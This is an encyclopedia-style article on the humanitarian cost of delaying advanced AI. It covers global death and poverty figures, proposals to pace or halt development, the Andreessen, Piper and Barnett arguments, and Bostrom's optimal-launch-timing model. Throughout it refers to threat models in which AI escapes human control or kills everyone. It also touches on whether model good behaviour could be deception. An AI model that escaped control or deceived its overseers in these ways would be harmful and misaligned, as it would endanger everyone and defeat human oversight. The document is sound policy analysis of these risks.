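# The Humanitarian Cost of Delaying Advanced AI

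## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The humanitarian cost of delaying advanced AI is the death and suffering that would occur because its benefits arrive later than they could have. "Advanced AI" here means AI that can do the work of top human researchers or better. Many people who build or study AI expect such systems to speed up medical research and economic growth, and many of them also think the systems could escape human control and kill everyone. Slower development might give engineers time to make the systems safe, but in the meantime people would keep dying of diseases that the systems might have helped to cure. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how large the humanitarian cost is, who would bear it and what the delay would achieve.

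Some people see reasons both to speed up AI development and to slow it down. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to call for slower AI development. In the same essay, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

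### The argument in steps

In its plainest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Every year tens of millions of people die of causes that better medicine or higher incomes could prevent.
2. Advanced AI would speed up science and growth so much that many of these deaths would no longer happen.
3. If advanced AI arrives later, the cures and the growth arrive later too.
4. Some people will therefore die in the interval whom an earlier arrival would have saved. Delay costs lives.

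The argument concludes only that delaying advanced AI would lead to lives being lost, and leaves open whether delay is still justified. Even people who want AI development to halt accept this conclusion in some form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for such a halt, and the first drawback the paper lists is that a halt forgoes beneficial AI capabilities. Concluding that AI should not be delayed requires a further premise, that the lives saved by making a catastrophe less likely would not outnumber the lives lost to delay.

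The argument also depends on two assumptions. One is a forecast of how quickly a research breakthrough will reduce deaths. The other is that the benefits require the systems a slowdown would delay, though some of those benefits might come from AI that already exists.

### How many people die, and how many are poor

The United Nations produces the standard estimates of deaths worldwide. Using its 2024 revision, Statistics Times (2025) gives 63.14 million deaths for 2025, or 172,975 a day, up from 62.39 million in 2024. The totals for both years are projections, since the historical series in Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024), which uses the same revision, stops at 2023. The next update is due in July 2027. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the total for 2023 at about 61 million, or 167,000 a day.

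Writers on this subject quote both 150,000 and 170,000 deaths a day. The figure of 170,000 is the current one, rounded. A rate of 150,000 a day comes to just under 55 million a year, well below any current estimate, so that figure probably dates from a time when fewer people died each year. The annual total keeps rising because the world's population is growing older, as Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) explain in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, and the UN projects that it will reach 122.9 million in 2100.

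The share of deaths that come from aging is harder to measure. Doctors record a stroke, a cancer or a failing heart, and analysts choose whether to call that death "age-related". Advocates of longevity research often put the share at about two-thirds, or some 115,000 people a day at today's rate, but this is an unofficial estimate. Death records can hardly settle the question because, according to WHO, only about a third of the deaths in 2023 were reported with any information on cause, and only about a fifth had meaningful codes from the international classification of diseases. The nearest official substitute is age at death. The United Nations reports that 17 percent of deaths in 1995 occurred at age 80 or higher and expects the share to pass one half by the late 2050s. As that share rises, the number of lives at stake in a delay depends increasingly on whether AI can do anything about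 aging itself.

Children make up a smaller part of the total. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, 2.3 million of them newborns. That is about 13,400 a day, or 8 percent of all deaths. In *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), UN IGME, the UN group behind the estimate, counts another 2.1 million deaths among older children, adolescents and youth. Under-five deaths have fallen by more than half since 2000, though the decline has slowed by more than 60 percent since 2015. Most of these children could have lived with proven, low-cost care. The argument therefore uses "preventable" both for deaths like that of a newborn with an infection, who usually needs a clinic and a cheap drug, and for deaths like that of a ninety-year-old with a worn-out heart, who needs a treatment that nobody has invented.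 New science would do most to prevent the second kind.

Poverty enters the argument both as a cause of early death and as suffering in its own right. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people, one in ten, living on less than $3.00 a day, a rate that has not changed since 2019. The number was around 2.3 billion in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview, which credits most of the fall to broad economic growth in East and South Asia. If poverty had kept falling as fast as it did from 2000 to 2013, 243 million fewer people would be poor today. At the growth rates of the past decade, the number of poor people will be higher in 2030 than it is now. The earlier fall gives hope to anyone who expects AI to restart growth, but by 2030, 87 percent of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in places with conflict, weak institutions,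 or both, and new technology tends to reach such places late.

### Whose lives count, and in what unit

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, which in this debate usually means people now alive. On this view, getting a heart drug in 2032 instead of 2042 would greatly benefit today's 75-year-olds, but a larger population in the year 2500 would not benefit anyone in particular. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used a view of this kind to model which launch date for advanced AI would be best for people alive today.

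The impersonal view counts the welfare of all possible future people, including those who may never exist. If a disaster killed everyone in 2035, a person with this view would count as a loss both the billions of deaths and the far greater number of people who would never be born. The harm from postponing a cure by ten years would seem small by comparison. Much of the disagreement over delay starts with whether to take this view, before anyone makes numerical estimates.

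Extinction risk means the probability that AI kills all humans, for instance by releasing engineered diseases. Existential risk also includes any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. The difference affects the calculations because people alive today could survive some existential catastrophes in tolerable health.

The probabilities that people quote often don't separate extinction from other catastrophes. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. Amodei estimates a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither wording isolates extinction,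 so neither number can be used directly to calculate how many people now alive would die.

The loss from delay can be counted in deaths, life-years or quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A count of deaths gives the same weight to a baby and a 90-year-old man. A count of life-years adds up how much longer each person would have lived. QALYs also weight each year by the person's health, so a year in full health counts as 1 and a year at half quality as 0.5. Saving a newborn who goes on to live 70 healthy years yields 70 QALYs, while giving an 85-year-old four more years at half quality yields 2. Models of delay also use the mortality hazard, which is the chance per year that a living person dies. With 63 million deaths a year among about 8.2 billion people, the world average is a little under 0.8 percent, but the hazard is a tiny fraction of that for a child in a rich country and many times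 higher for a 90-year-old man.

### How long a delay

"Delay" means that advanced AI arrives any amount later than it otherwise would, and people use the word for measures that differ in length by a factor of more than a thousand.

Amodei's proposal, which he calls pacing, is among the mildest. Companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out principles for legislation that would slow development.

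One of the principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company that trains a model well beyond the existing frontier (the most capable models at the time) would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company is also delaying the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

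A 14-day wait can delay advanced AI by more than 14 days, because it recurs with each new model, or by less, because other work continues in the meantime. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who thinks Anthropic should abandon the project altogether, assumes six more generations of models before the company loses control. At 14 days each, the delay would total 84 days, on the generous assumption that nothing advances during a wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a forecasting model's estimate that keeping up the 14-day wait throughout would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The model also estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low.

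Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a far longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans, from 2030 to 2040. They make a deal in 2029, after which companies around the world scale up slowly and in the open. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". The length of even this delay depends on a guess about when superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. The AI Futures Project estimates on its *AI 2040* page that companies would take 1 to 10 years from 2026 to build smarter-than-human AI, so an arrival in 2040 could be about 4 to 13 years late.

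Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. On that premise, no fixed number of years is long enough. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty based on this conclusion. It would restrict research on better algorithms and ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, a limit that several models in use in 2025 had already exceeded. The halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". Without such a treaty, the delay would be much shorter. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

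The table shows how many people die worldwide, from all causes, in each of these lengths of time at the 2025 rate.

| Measure | How much later advanced AI might come | Deaths worldwide in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay at Anthropic | 2–3 days (Lifland) | 0.35–0.5 million |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 4 weeks (Lifland) | 5 million |
| Legal wait of 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months (Lifland) | 18–26 million |
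| Pacing that buys "an extra year or two" | 1–2 years (Amodei) | 63–126 million |
| Negotiated slowdown until 2040 | about 10 years (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | 630 million |
| Open-ended halt | no fixed end; 20 years as an example | 1.3 billion |

The right-hand column shows the scale of the problem and should not be read as the delay cost. Reading it that way would mean counting everyone whom no AI would have saved and assuming that nothing improves during a slowdown. Under both long proposals, some things would still improve. The treaty would leave current, safe AI applications in use, and Rodriguez and Cox, presenting the 2040 scenario on a podcast, describe "economic growth roughly doubling every year" during the slowdown.

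### Where the sides part

Two people can accept every figure above and still disagree about delay, often for ethical reasons. Someone who counts only people now alive may object that a decade is a large part of the time many of them have left, while someone who counts future generations equally would accept almost any delay that makes their existence more secure. The first position, called a person-affecting view, does not necessarily favor speed, because extinction would kill everyone now alive, young and old. People may also disagree about whether to count deaths or life-years lost. If a cure comes too late for an 88-year-old, the loss counts for much less in life-years than in deaths, unless the cure would have given that person decades more.

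Other disagreements are about facts. One is whether a superb AI researcher would cut mortality within a few years, or whether clinical trials, factories and hospitals would limit how fast it falls. Another is whether a villager in a country at war would see any of the gains within the diffusion lag, the time between an invention's first use and its wide use in a given country. Perhaps existing models could deliver much of the medicine even if no more advanced ones were built, in which case a slowdown would cause far fewer deaths than the table suggests. Faster development may also do harm well short of extinction, through cyberattacks, engineered diseases or mass unemployment, and those harms should be weighed against the benefits of the cures.

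The break-even risk reduction is how much a year of delay must lower extinction risk to offset the harm the delay causes. Amodei believes that a year or two of careful work would lower the risk a great deal. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, and Häggström sees no case for continuing at all.

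## The case that delay lets people die who could be saved

### Andreessen's charge of murder

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology companies, made the argument bluntly in his October 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*: "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). If people prevent an AI from existing and someone dies whom it could have saved, he calls the death "a form of murder".

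TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists some of the deaths Andreessen had in mind: car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. A car doesn't need AI as capable as a top scientist to drive itself safely, so a slowdown at the frontier might not add to road deaths. It could add to pandemic deaths if the vaccine depended on AI that nobody had yet built.

In a second article a day later, Fortune (2023) asked what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. 404 Media likewise accused him of fighting a strawman. That objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because the treaty that Scher and colleagues have since drafted would ban any training run above a certain size, including runs for medical research.

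Andreessen is wrong to use the word "murder", because a murderer means to kill and the people who want slower AI are trying to prevent deaths. Without that word, his claim is that a well-meant policy can cause unintended deaths, which is true of many policies.

### Why Piper counts the cost and still favors slowing down

The journalist Kelsey Piper had made the case more carefully earlier in 2023, in *The costs of caution*. She was responding to Josh Cason, a Twitter user who had objected on behalf of terminally ill people to calls for a moratorium. Some of those people would not live until Christmas. Piper wanted AI to advance much more slowly, but she thought Cason's objection deserved full consideration.

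Piper argues that there are too few researchers. Tens of thousands of people work on problems such as vaccines, cancer, aging and clean energy, and every field has dozens of useful subproblems that nobody is studying. If a company trained an AI that does research as well as a human expert, the computers used to train it could then run many copies at once. Piper cites a colleague's estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, could perform tens of millions of tasks in parallel. Medicine might go from tens of thousands of top researchers to hundreds of millions of better ones, which she puts at more than a thousand times the present effort. She concludes that anyone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such an AI.

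A thousand times the effort may not bring results a thousand times faster. One reader pointed out that scientists designed the COVID vaccine in almost no time, but that trials, manufacturing and distribution took far longer. Someone replied in another comment that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, arrived in 2035, a cure might be ready in 2040 instead of 2200, even after years of trials. However slow the trials are, postponing AGI by a year postpones the cure by about a year, as long as nothing else holds it up.

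Piper's grandparents were in their nineties when she wrote. She thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years, but she still wanted to slow down because the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seemed to her too high. If a cure comes late, some people die waiting for it, but everyone after them can still benefit, which would be impossible if AI killed everyone.

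She also believes that more time would make AI safer. Her high estimate of the risk is based on the assumption that developers make little progress on safety, and she is optimistic about what they could do with a lot more time. Without that belief, her conclusion would not follow, because a slowdown would cause all the deaths she describes and only postpone the catastrophe.

Piper also criticizes people on her own side who argue for caution by asking why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys. She replies that fear of AI and hope for it rest on the same forecast, that AI may come to do everything people can do and much more. Someone who thinks AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone has little reason to assume that it could make only small advances in medicine.

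### Barnett's case for people alive today

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) agrees with Piper about the benefits of AI but rejects her reasons for waiting. He posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people seeking the most effective ways to do good, where his position is unusual. He supports faster AI largely because he expects it to bring billions of people now alive quicker medical advances, far greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. Much of the essay disputes the claim that the far future outweighs these benefits. In comments on the same site in 2025, he argued that there is nothing exotic about giving substantial weight to people who already exist, since most economic and political analysis does so implicitly.

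In the 2025 comments, Barnett says that safe development and fast development both matter, and he approves of companies such as Anthropic for pursuing both. He thinks this attitude makes sense for anyone who believes that the risk of catastrophe is low, or who doubts that delay would reduce it much, and he holds both views. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one percentage point.

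Barnett doubts the value of delay because of the history of other technologies. Planes, cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed the next version. He thinks language models are improving in the same way, and he sees no evidence that their good behavior is an elaborate deception. A commenter called titotal agreed that people learn to handle a technology as it spreads, but said this is harder when change is very fast. On that view, the history supports continued use at a moderate speed more than it supports acceleration. Those earlier accidents also left people alive to study them. Nobody could study an AI failure that killed everyone, so learning from mistakes would work only if smaller failures came first and gave enough warning.

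Barnett also answers Fortune's question about who wants to slow medical AI. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing the large language models that worry people. Barnett replied that AI agents able to do many different jobs will matter much more for health. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners also required new industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. He expects cures for cancer and aging to need similar support from manufacturing and distribution, which a purely medical AI could not supply. People fear the agents that could supply it, and he thinks those agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. If he is right, a slowdown aimed at dangerous systems would slow medicine too.

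Like Piper, Barnett says that the danger and the benefit come from the same abilities. In one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's extinction scenarios, AI quickly develops molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living cells. Barnett answers that such technology could just as easily cure aging. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that the benefits could be wonderful, but write that "if we rush to try to reap those benefits, we get nothing." Yudkowsky himself spent several years trying to hasten AI, until he concluded that a powerful AI would not have good aims unless people first worked out how to give it some. The technology Barnett describes could be used to cure aging or to cause extinction, but that does not make the two uses equally likely.

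In another comment, Barnett compares AI to earlier technological change. He argues that technology has always threatened the world people grew up in, and says he would gladly give up the world he knows for material progress, as his ancestors did when their way of life disappeared. The comparison fits awkwardly with his concern for people now alive, because the gains from that earlier change went largely to descendants, who could be glad of it even if it had been bad for the people who lived through it. If AI caused human extinction, there would be no human descendants to benefit.

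Barnett concedes that his case depends in large part on the risk being low. He wrote this in a discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to launch advanced AI if only people now alive count. The risk matters to his case because extinction would kill the same people he hopes to save. In his essay, he calls the probability of extinction directly caused by AI "very low". In the 2025 comments he gives a figure of around 1 percent for this century, but that is for the end of all intelligent life, including AIs, so it excludes cases where AI kills every human and survives. Barnett and Piper both care about the sick and the old, and they disagree mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether waiting would prevent it.

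### Relatives who died shortly before a cure

People on both sides of the debate tell stories about loved ones. Barnett writes that advanced AI could save many of his relatives from death or serious illness, but that they will probably die before it arrives if it is delayed by many years. He adds that most people have relatives in the same position.

In the podcast interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), John Collison asked whether the biggest risk might be that slightly bad regulation would deprive people of AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died a few years too early for a cure, replied that such deaths in his family had made him understand what was at stake. He opposed a pause but proposed slowing down slightly. If AI could make the economy grow by 10 percent a year, he suggested, society might accept 9 percent to insure against disaster. At 9 percent, an economy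 takes about eleven years to reach the size it would reach in ten at 10 percent.

Thirteen months later, Amodei was calling for slower development. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes his explanation that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. (rahulxyz thinks people should ignore what AI companies say about risk, since they have kept releasing stronger models.) Amodei had suffered the same loss in both years, but his estimate of the danger had changed.

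One reader of Piper's essay had thought about the question while his wife was dying. He concluded that the risks were still too great, even if people like her would not benefit.

These stories show that a few years can decide whether a particular person lives, which is easy to forget when planning a delay. They are weaker evidence about AI. Amodei's father died before advanced AI existed, and the cure that came too late for him was developed without it, so his death shows the value of faster medical progress, however it is achieved. Families also learn only afterward that a cure was close. Someone who is ill today can't know whether a treatment is three years away or thirty, or whether a faster AI program would change that. The stories are also bound to be one-sided, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and so no family can describe losing someone to it.

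### Whether delay harms people or fails to help them

Barnett and several critics argued about whether a slowdown harms the people who die waiting for a cure or only fails to help them. This matters because most people demand a stronger justification for harming someone than for not helping them. Barnett argued that if he has cancer and someone stops the cure from being developed in time, that person has harmed him, whatever they call it. One critic replied that the disease kills the patient, and that calling the delay "harm" makes regulation unfairly hard to justify.

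The critic's main example is a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure. Disappointed patients can't sue her, but they can sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer. The example works well for a company that slows down by choice, as Anthropic does with its 14-day wait, because sick people have no general right to a researcher's future work and she may stop for any reason. It works less well for a law that makes her stop. The critic says forced retirement harms the scientist and not her future patients, but a patient might reasonably feel that the official who forced her out took something from him too. Lawsuits are also a poor test of right and wrong, since a government can do people serious wrong and still be immune from suit.

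Barnett replies that a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine harms patients, just as a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient's life harms that patient. He is right that using force to stop a rescue is different from declining to attempt one. But the surgeon has a known patient and an operation that would work, while an AI company has neither a cure nor any certainty of finding one. The surgeon's operation also endangers nobody else, whereas advanced AI might. If the operation had a chance of releasing a gas that would kill everyone in the hospital, it might be right to stop the surgeon even though the patient would die.

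The critic also noticed that the patient can sue the surgeon if she walks out halfway through the operation, even though nobody forced her to leave. So force can't fully explain why the patient was wronged. It also matters that she had taken on his care and that he was depending on her. No AI company has taken on the care of the world's cancer patients in that way, even if its founders talk about curing cancer.

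The closest comparison to a pause in AI development is a regulator blocking a cure. An agency that refuses a research grant withholds its own money, which looks like failing to help. An agency that bans a finished drug known to work keeps a patient from something he could otherwise have had, so Barnett's word "harm" seems fair. A pause falls between these cases. The government would be using force, but against research that has an unknown result and might kill people who never agreed to the risk. Societies already restrict some research of this kind. Readers of Piper's essay mentioned clinical trials, where caution means that some patients get a treatment too late, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

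The distinction between harming and failing to help can also count against AI companies. In 2025 a critic asked Barnett who had given them the right to risk eight billion lives. Barnett replied that he judges actions by their consequences and gives little weight to the idea that causing harm is worse than allowing it. In the later discussion he said that, for assigning blame, forcibly preventing progress is very different from merely not pursuing it. He can hold both views if blame and the right policy are separate questions. In that case the gunman example helps assign blame for a slowdown but doesn't settle whether to have one. If the distinction does matter for policy, it also applies to companies that expose everyone to a risk of death, and they may need the stronger justification. The critic noted that Bostrom avoids the problem by writing of the "cost" of delay, a term that is neutral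 about blame.

### The fear that a pause would never end

Most versions of the argument assume that advanced AI will arrive eventually and concern how many people will die before it does. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, fears that a pause now would mean it never arrives. The post, published on the forum LessWrong on November 30, 2026, turns around the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book: "if no one builds it, everyone dies." wolajacy argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because everyone would go on dying as people always have.

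wolajacy attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper and more powerful computer chips, and to rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market sentiment. If a pause broke the momentum, investors might leave and be hard to win back. The result would probably be an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or interest, in which progress came only from Moore's law.

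In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people would hardly forget about a technology with so much to offer. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that the choice is now or never, and say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds.

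wolajacy's own account of progress supports a long delay better than a permanent one. As long as chips keep getting cheaper, a training run that takes a vast investment today will cost less each decade, and someone will eventually be able to afford it without a boom. That may be little comfort to people alive now. A 20-year-old could wait thirty years for investors to return and still benefit, but for most 75-year-olds a thirty-year wait would be the same as never. The danger also depends on the kind of delay. A halt with no end date could well drive investors away, while a 14-day wait between models would give them little reason to leave.

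## Bostrom's model of the best launch date for people alive today

A long wait harms the old much more than the young, so any single launch date is a compromise between them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom looks for the date that would give people alive today the most total years of life. He wrote earlier papers, including *Astronomical Waste* (2003), from the standpoint of future generations instead. He treats the launch as one event on one day. A real launch would probably be more gradual, but he thinks the trade-off would be much the same.

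In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse a purely person-affecting view all things considered, but wanted to see what follows from it as one part of a more complicated ethics. A critic answered that the choice of view settles the result in advance, because anyone who assumes that only the present generation matters, and that only AI can make it immortal, will gamble almost anything on AI. That is a fair description of the simplest version of the model. In the later versions, the same ethical assumption leads to a best wait of anywhere from zero to many decades, depending on how dangerous AI is and how fast people can make it safer.

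### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, in which healthy people risk death for nothing. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease because, without superintelligence, nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. Without the operation, the patient would probably live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation itself is much more likely to kill the patient, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but might die in the meantime.

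The comparison to a patient with months to live roughly fits a frail 90-year-old, but not the average person, who has about 40 years left. The patient can also refuse treatment, whereas in Bostrom's model, as one commenter complained, a social planner decides for everybody.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He takes 40 years as the average remaining life without it, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

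(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence did nothing about aging and people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

At a 97 percent risk, everyone dies in 97 cases out of 100, and average life expectancy is kept up only by the many years each person gains in the other three. Bostrom adds in a footnote that x could also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore pass the same test. He replies that the test shows only whether average life expectancy rises, and that his later models add some of what it leaves out. The threshold also applies to extinction, not to every failure. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might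 leave people alive, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher.

### How long to wait for safer AI

A patient who can postpone surgery wants to know for how long. Bostrom's timing model answers this with four quantities:

- m0 is the mortality hazard before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year.
- m1 is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year.
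- p0 is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that probability. If the work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

A launch t years from now carries a risk of p0·e^(−rt), and the average person can expect to live this many more years:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1

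The part before the plus sign is the time people live while they wait. The rest is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

The best date comes from asking whether a little more waiting is worth it when the risk stands at p. Waiting lowers the risk at a rate of r × p. It also exposes people to the hazard m0, though a death during the wait costs someone a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m0 × (1 − p). People do get to live through the extra time, which is worth m1 on the same scale. The gains and the loss balance when r × p + m1 = m0 × (1 − p), and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

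p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the risk level at which it is best to launch is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6 percent. At that level, another year of work would remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2 percent of people would die that year whom a launch would have saved. If the risk starts at 20 percent, it takes about 0.7 years to fall to that level, and from 50 percent it takes 9.4 years. If the risk is below 18.6 percent, the best time to launch is now.

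How long it is best to wait depends heavily on the rate of safety progress. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50 percent, and its waits match those in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none |
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

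The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither fast nor very slow, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless. (For a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.) The result for very slow progress is hard to accept. If researchers had almost no idea how to make superintelligence safer, launching it at once would be best in the model, even at a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. This follows from the assumption that waiting only reduces risk slowly, while people keep dying at a steady rate. Nobody knows the true rate of safety progress, and Bostrom uses a wide range of values.

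Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) preceded Bostrom's model and also weighs the danger of launching AI against the dangers that build up during a delay. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

### Impatience, better lives and dislike of risk

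The basic model gives a year of life in the year 3000 the same value as next year. Many people care less about distant years, so Bostrom adds a discount rate, usually 3 percent a year. Most of the 1,400 years then count for very little, which makes a successful launch less valuable and waiting more attractive. The discount rate appears alongside m0 and r in the denominator of the formula, and the launch threshold falls from 18.6 to 15.1 percent.

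Discounting has odd effects when safety progress is very slow. At a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 0.1 percent a year, discounting raises the best wait from zero to 142 years. In practice, this means never launching, because even in the model only about 3 percent of the people it counts would still be alive by then.

Superintelligence might also make life better, and waiting postpones the improvement. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the threshold rises to 24.7 percent. A larger improvement raises it further, up to a limit of 34 percent with 10 percent safety progress and a 3 percent discount rate. Above that level, safety work improves the odds faster than waiting reduces the benefit. If the improvement is large enough, discounting starts to favor an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

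Few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. Bostrom therefore makes each extra year worth a little less than the one before. He raises the discounted total of quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a middle value from studies in health economics, so 35 times as many years are worth about 14 times as much. The economist Charles Jones found that his own model of AI risk was highly sensitive to this kind of assumption. Bostrom's setting is fairly mild. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip for double their remaining years but accept it for a little over two and a half times as many, which plenty of people would probably also refuse.

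The next table adds these changes one after another, with safety progress at 10 percent a year.

| Model | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 18.6% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15.1% |
| With life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 24.7% |
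| With dislike of risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 20.6% |

The waits change by a few years at most, but all four versions end with a launch at a risk that few people would accept from any other technology. Bostrom's comparison to surgery is apt, since patients accept such odds when the alternative is bad enough. Whether the alternative is that bad here depends on how many people would die during the wait.

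### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the model assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety work always proceeds at the same speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then splits the wait into the time before AGI is ready to deploy and a deliberate pause afterward. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that stage, followed by diminishing returns.

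He assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 or 10 percent for five years, and 2 percent from then on. The risk therefore falls by about 30 percent in the first 3.6 months and by nearly half in the first 1.3 years. Suppose AGI is five years away and safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year until then. The best pause is 3.6 months if a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, 1.3 years if it would carry 50 percent, and three years if it would carry 80 percent. In the 50 percent case, the risk would be about 15 percent at launch.

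If people could also shorten the years before AGI, it would often be best to do so. In the same example with a 20 percent starting risk, they would skip the five years, build AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years ahead of schedule. With a 50 percent risk, they would still skip the five years but pause for about four. At 80 percent, they would have no reason to launch early. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then take care over the last stage. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

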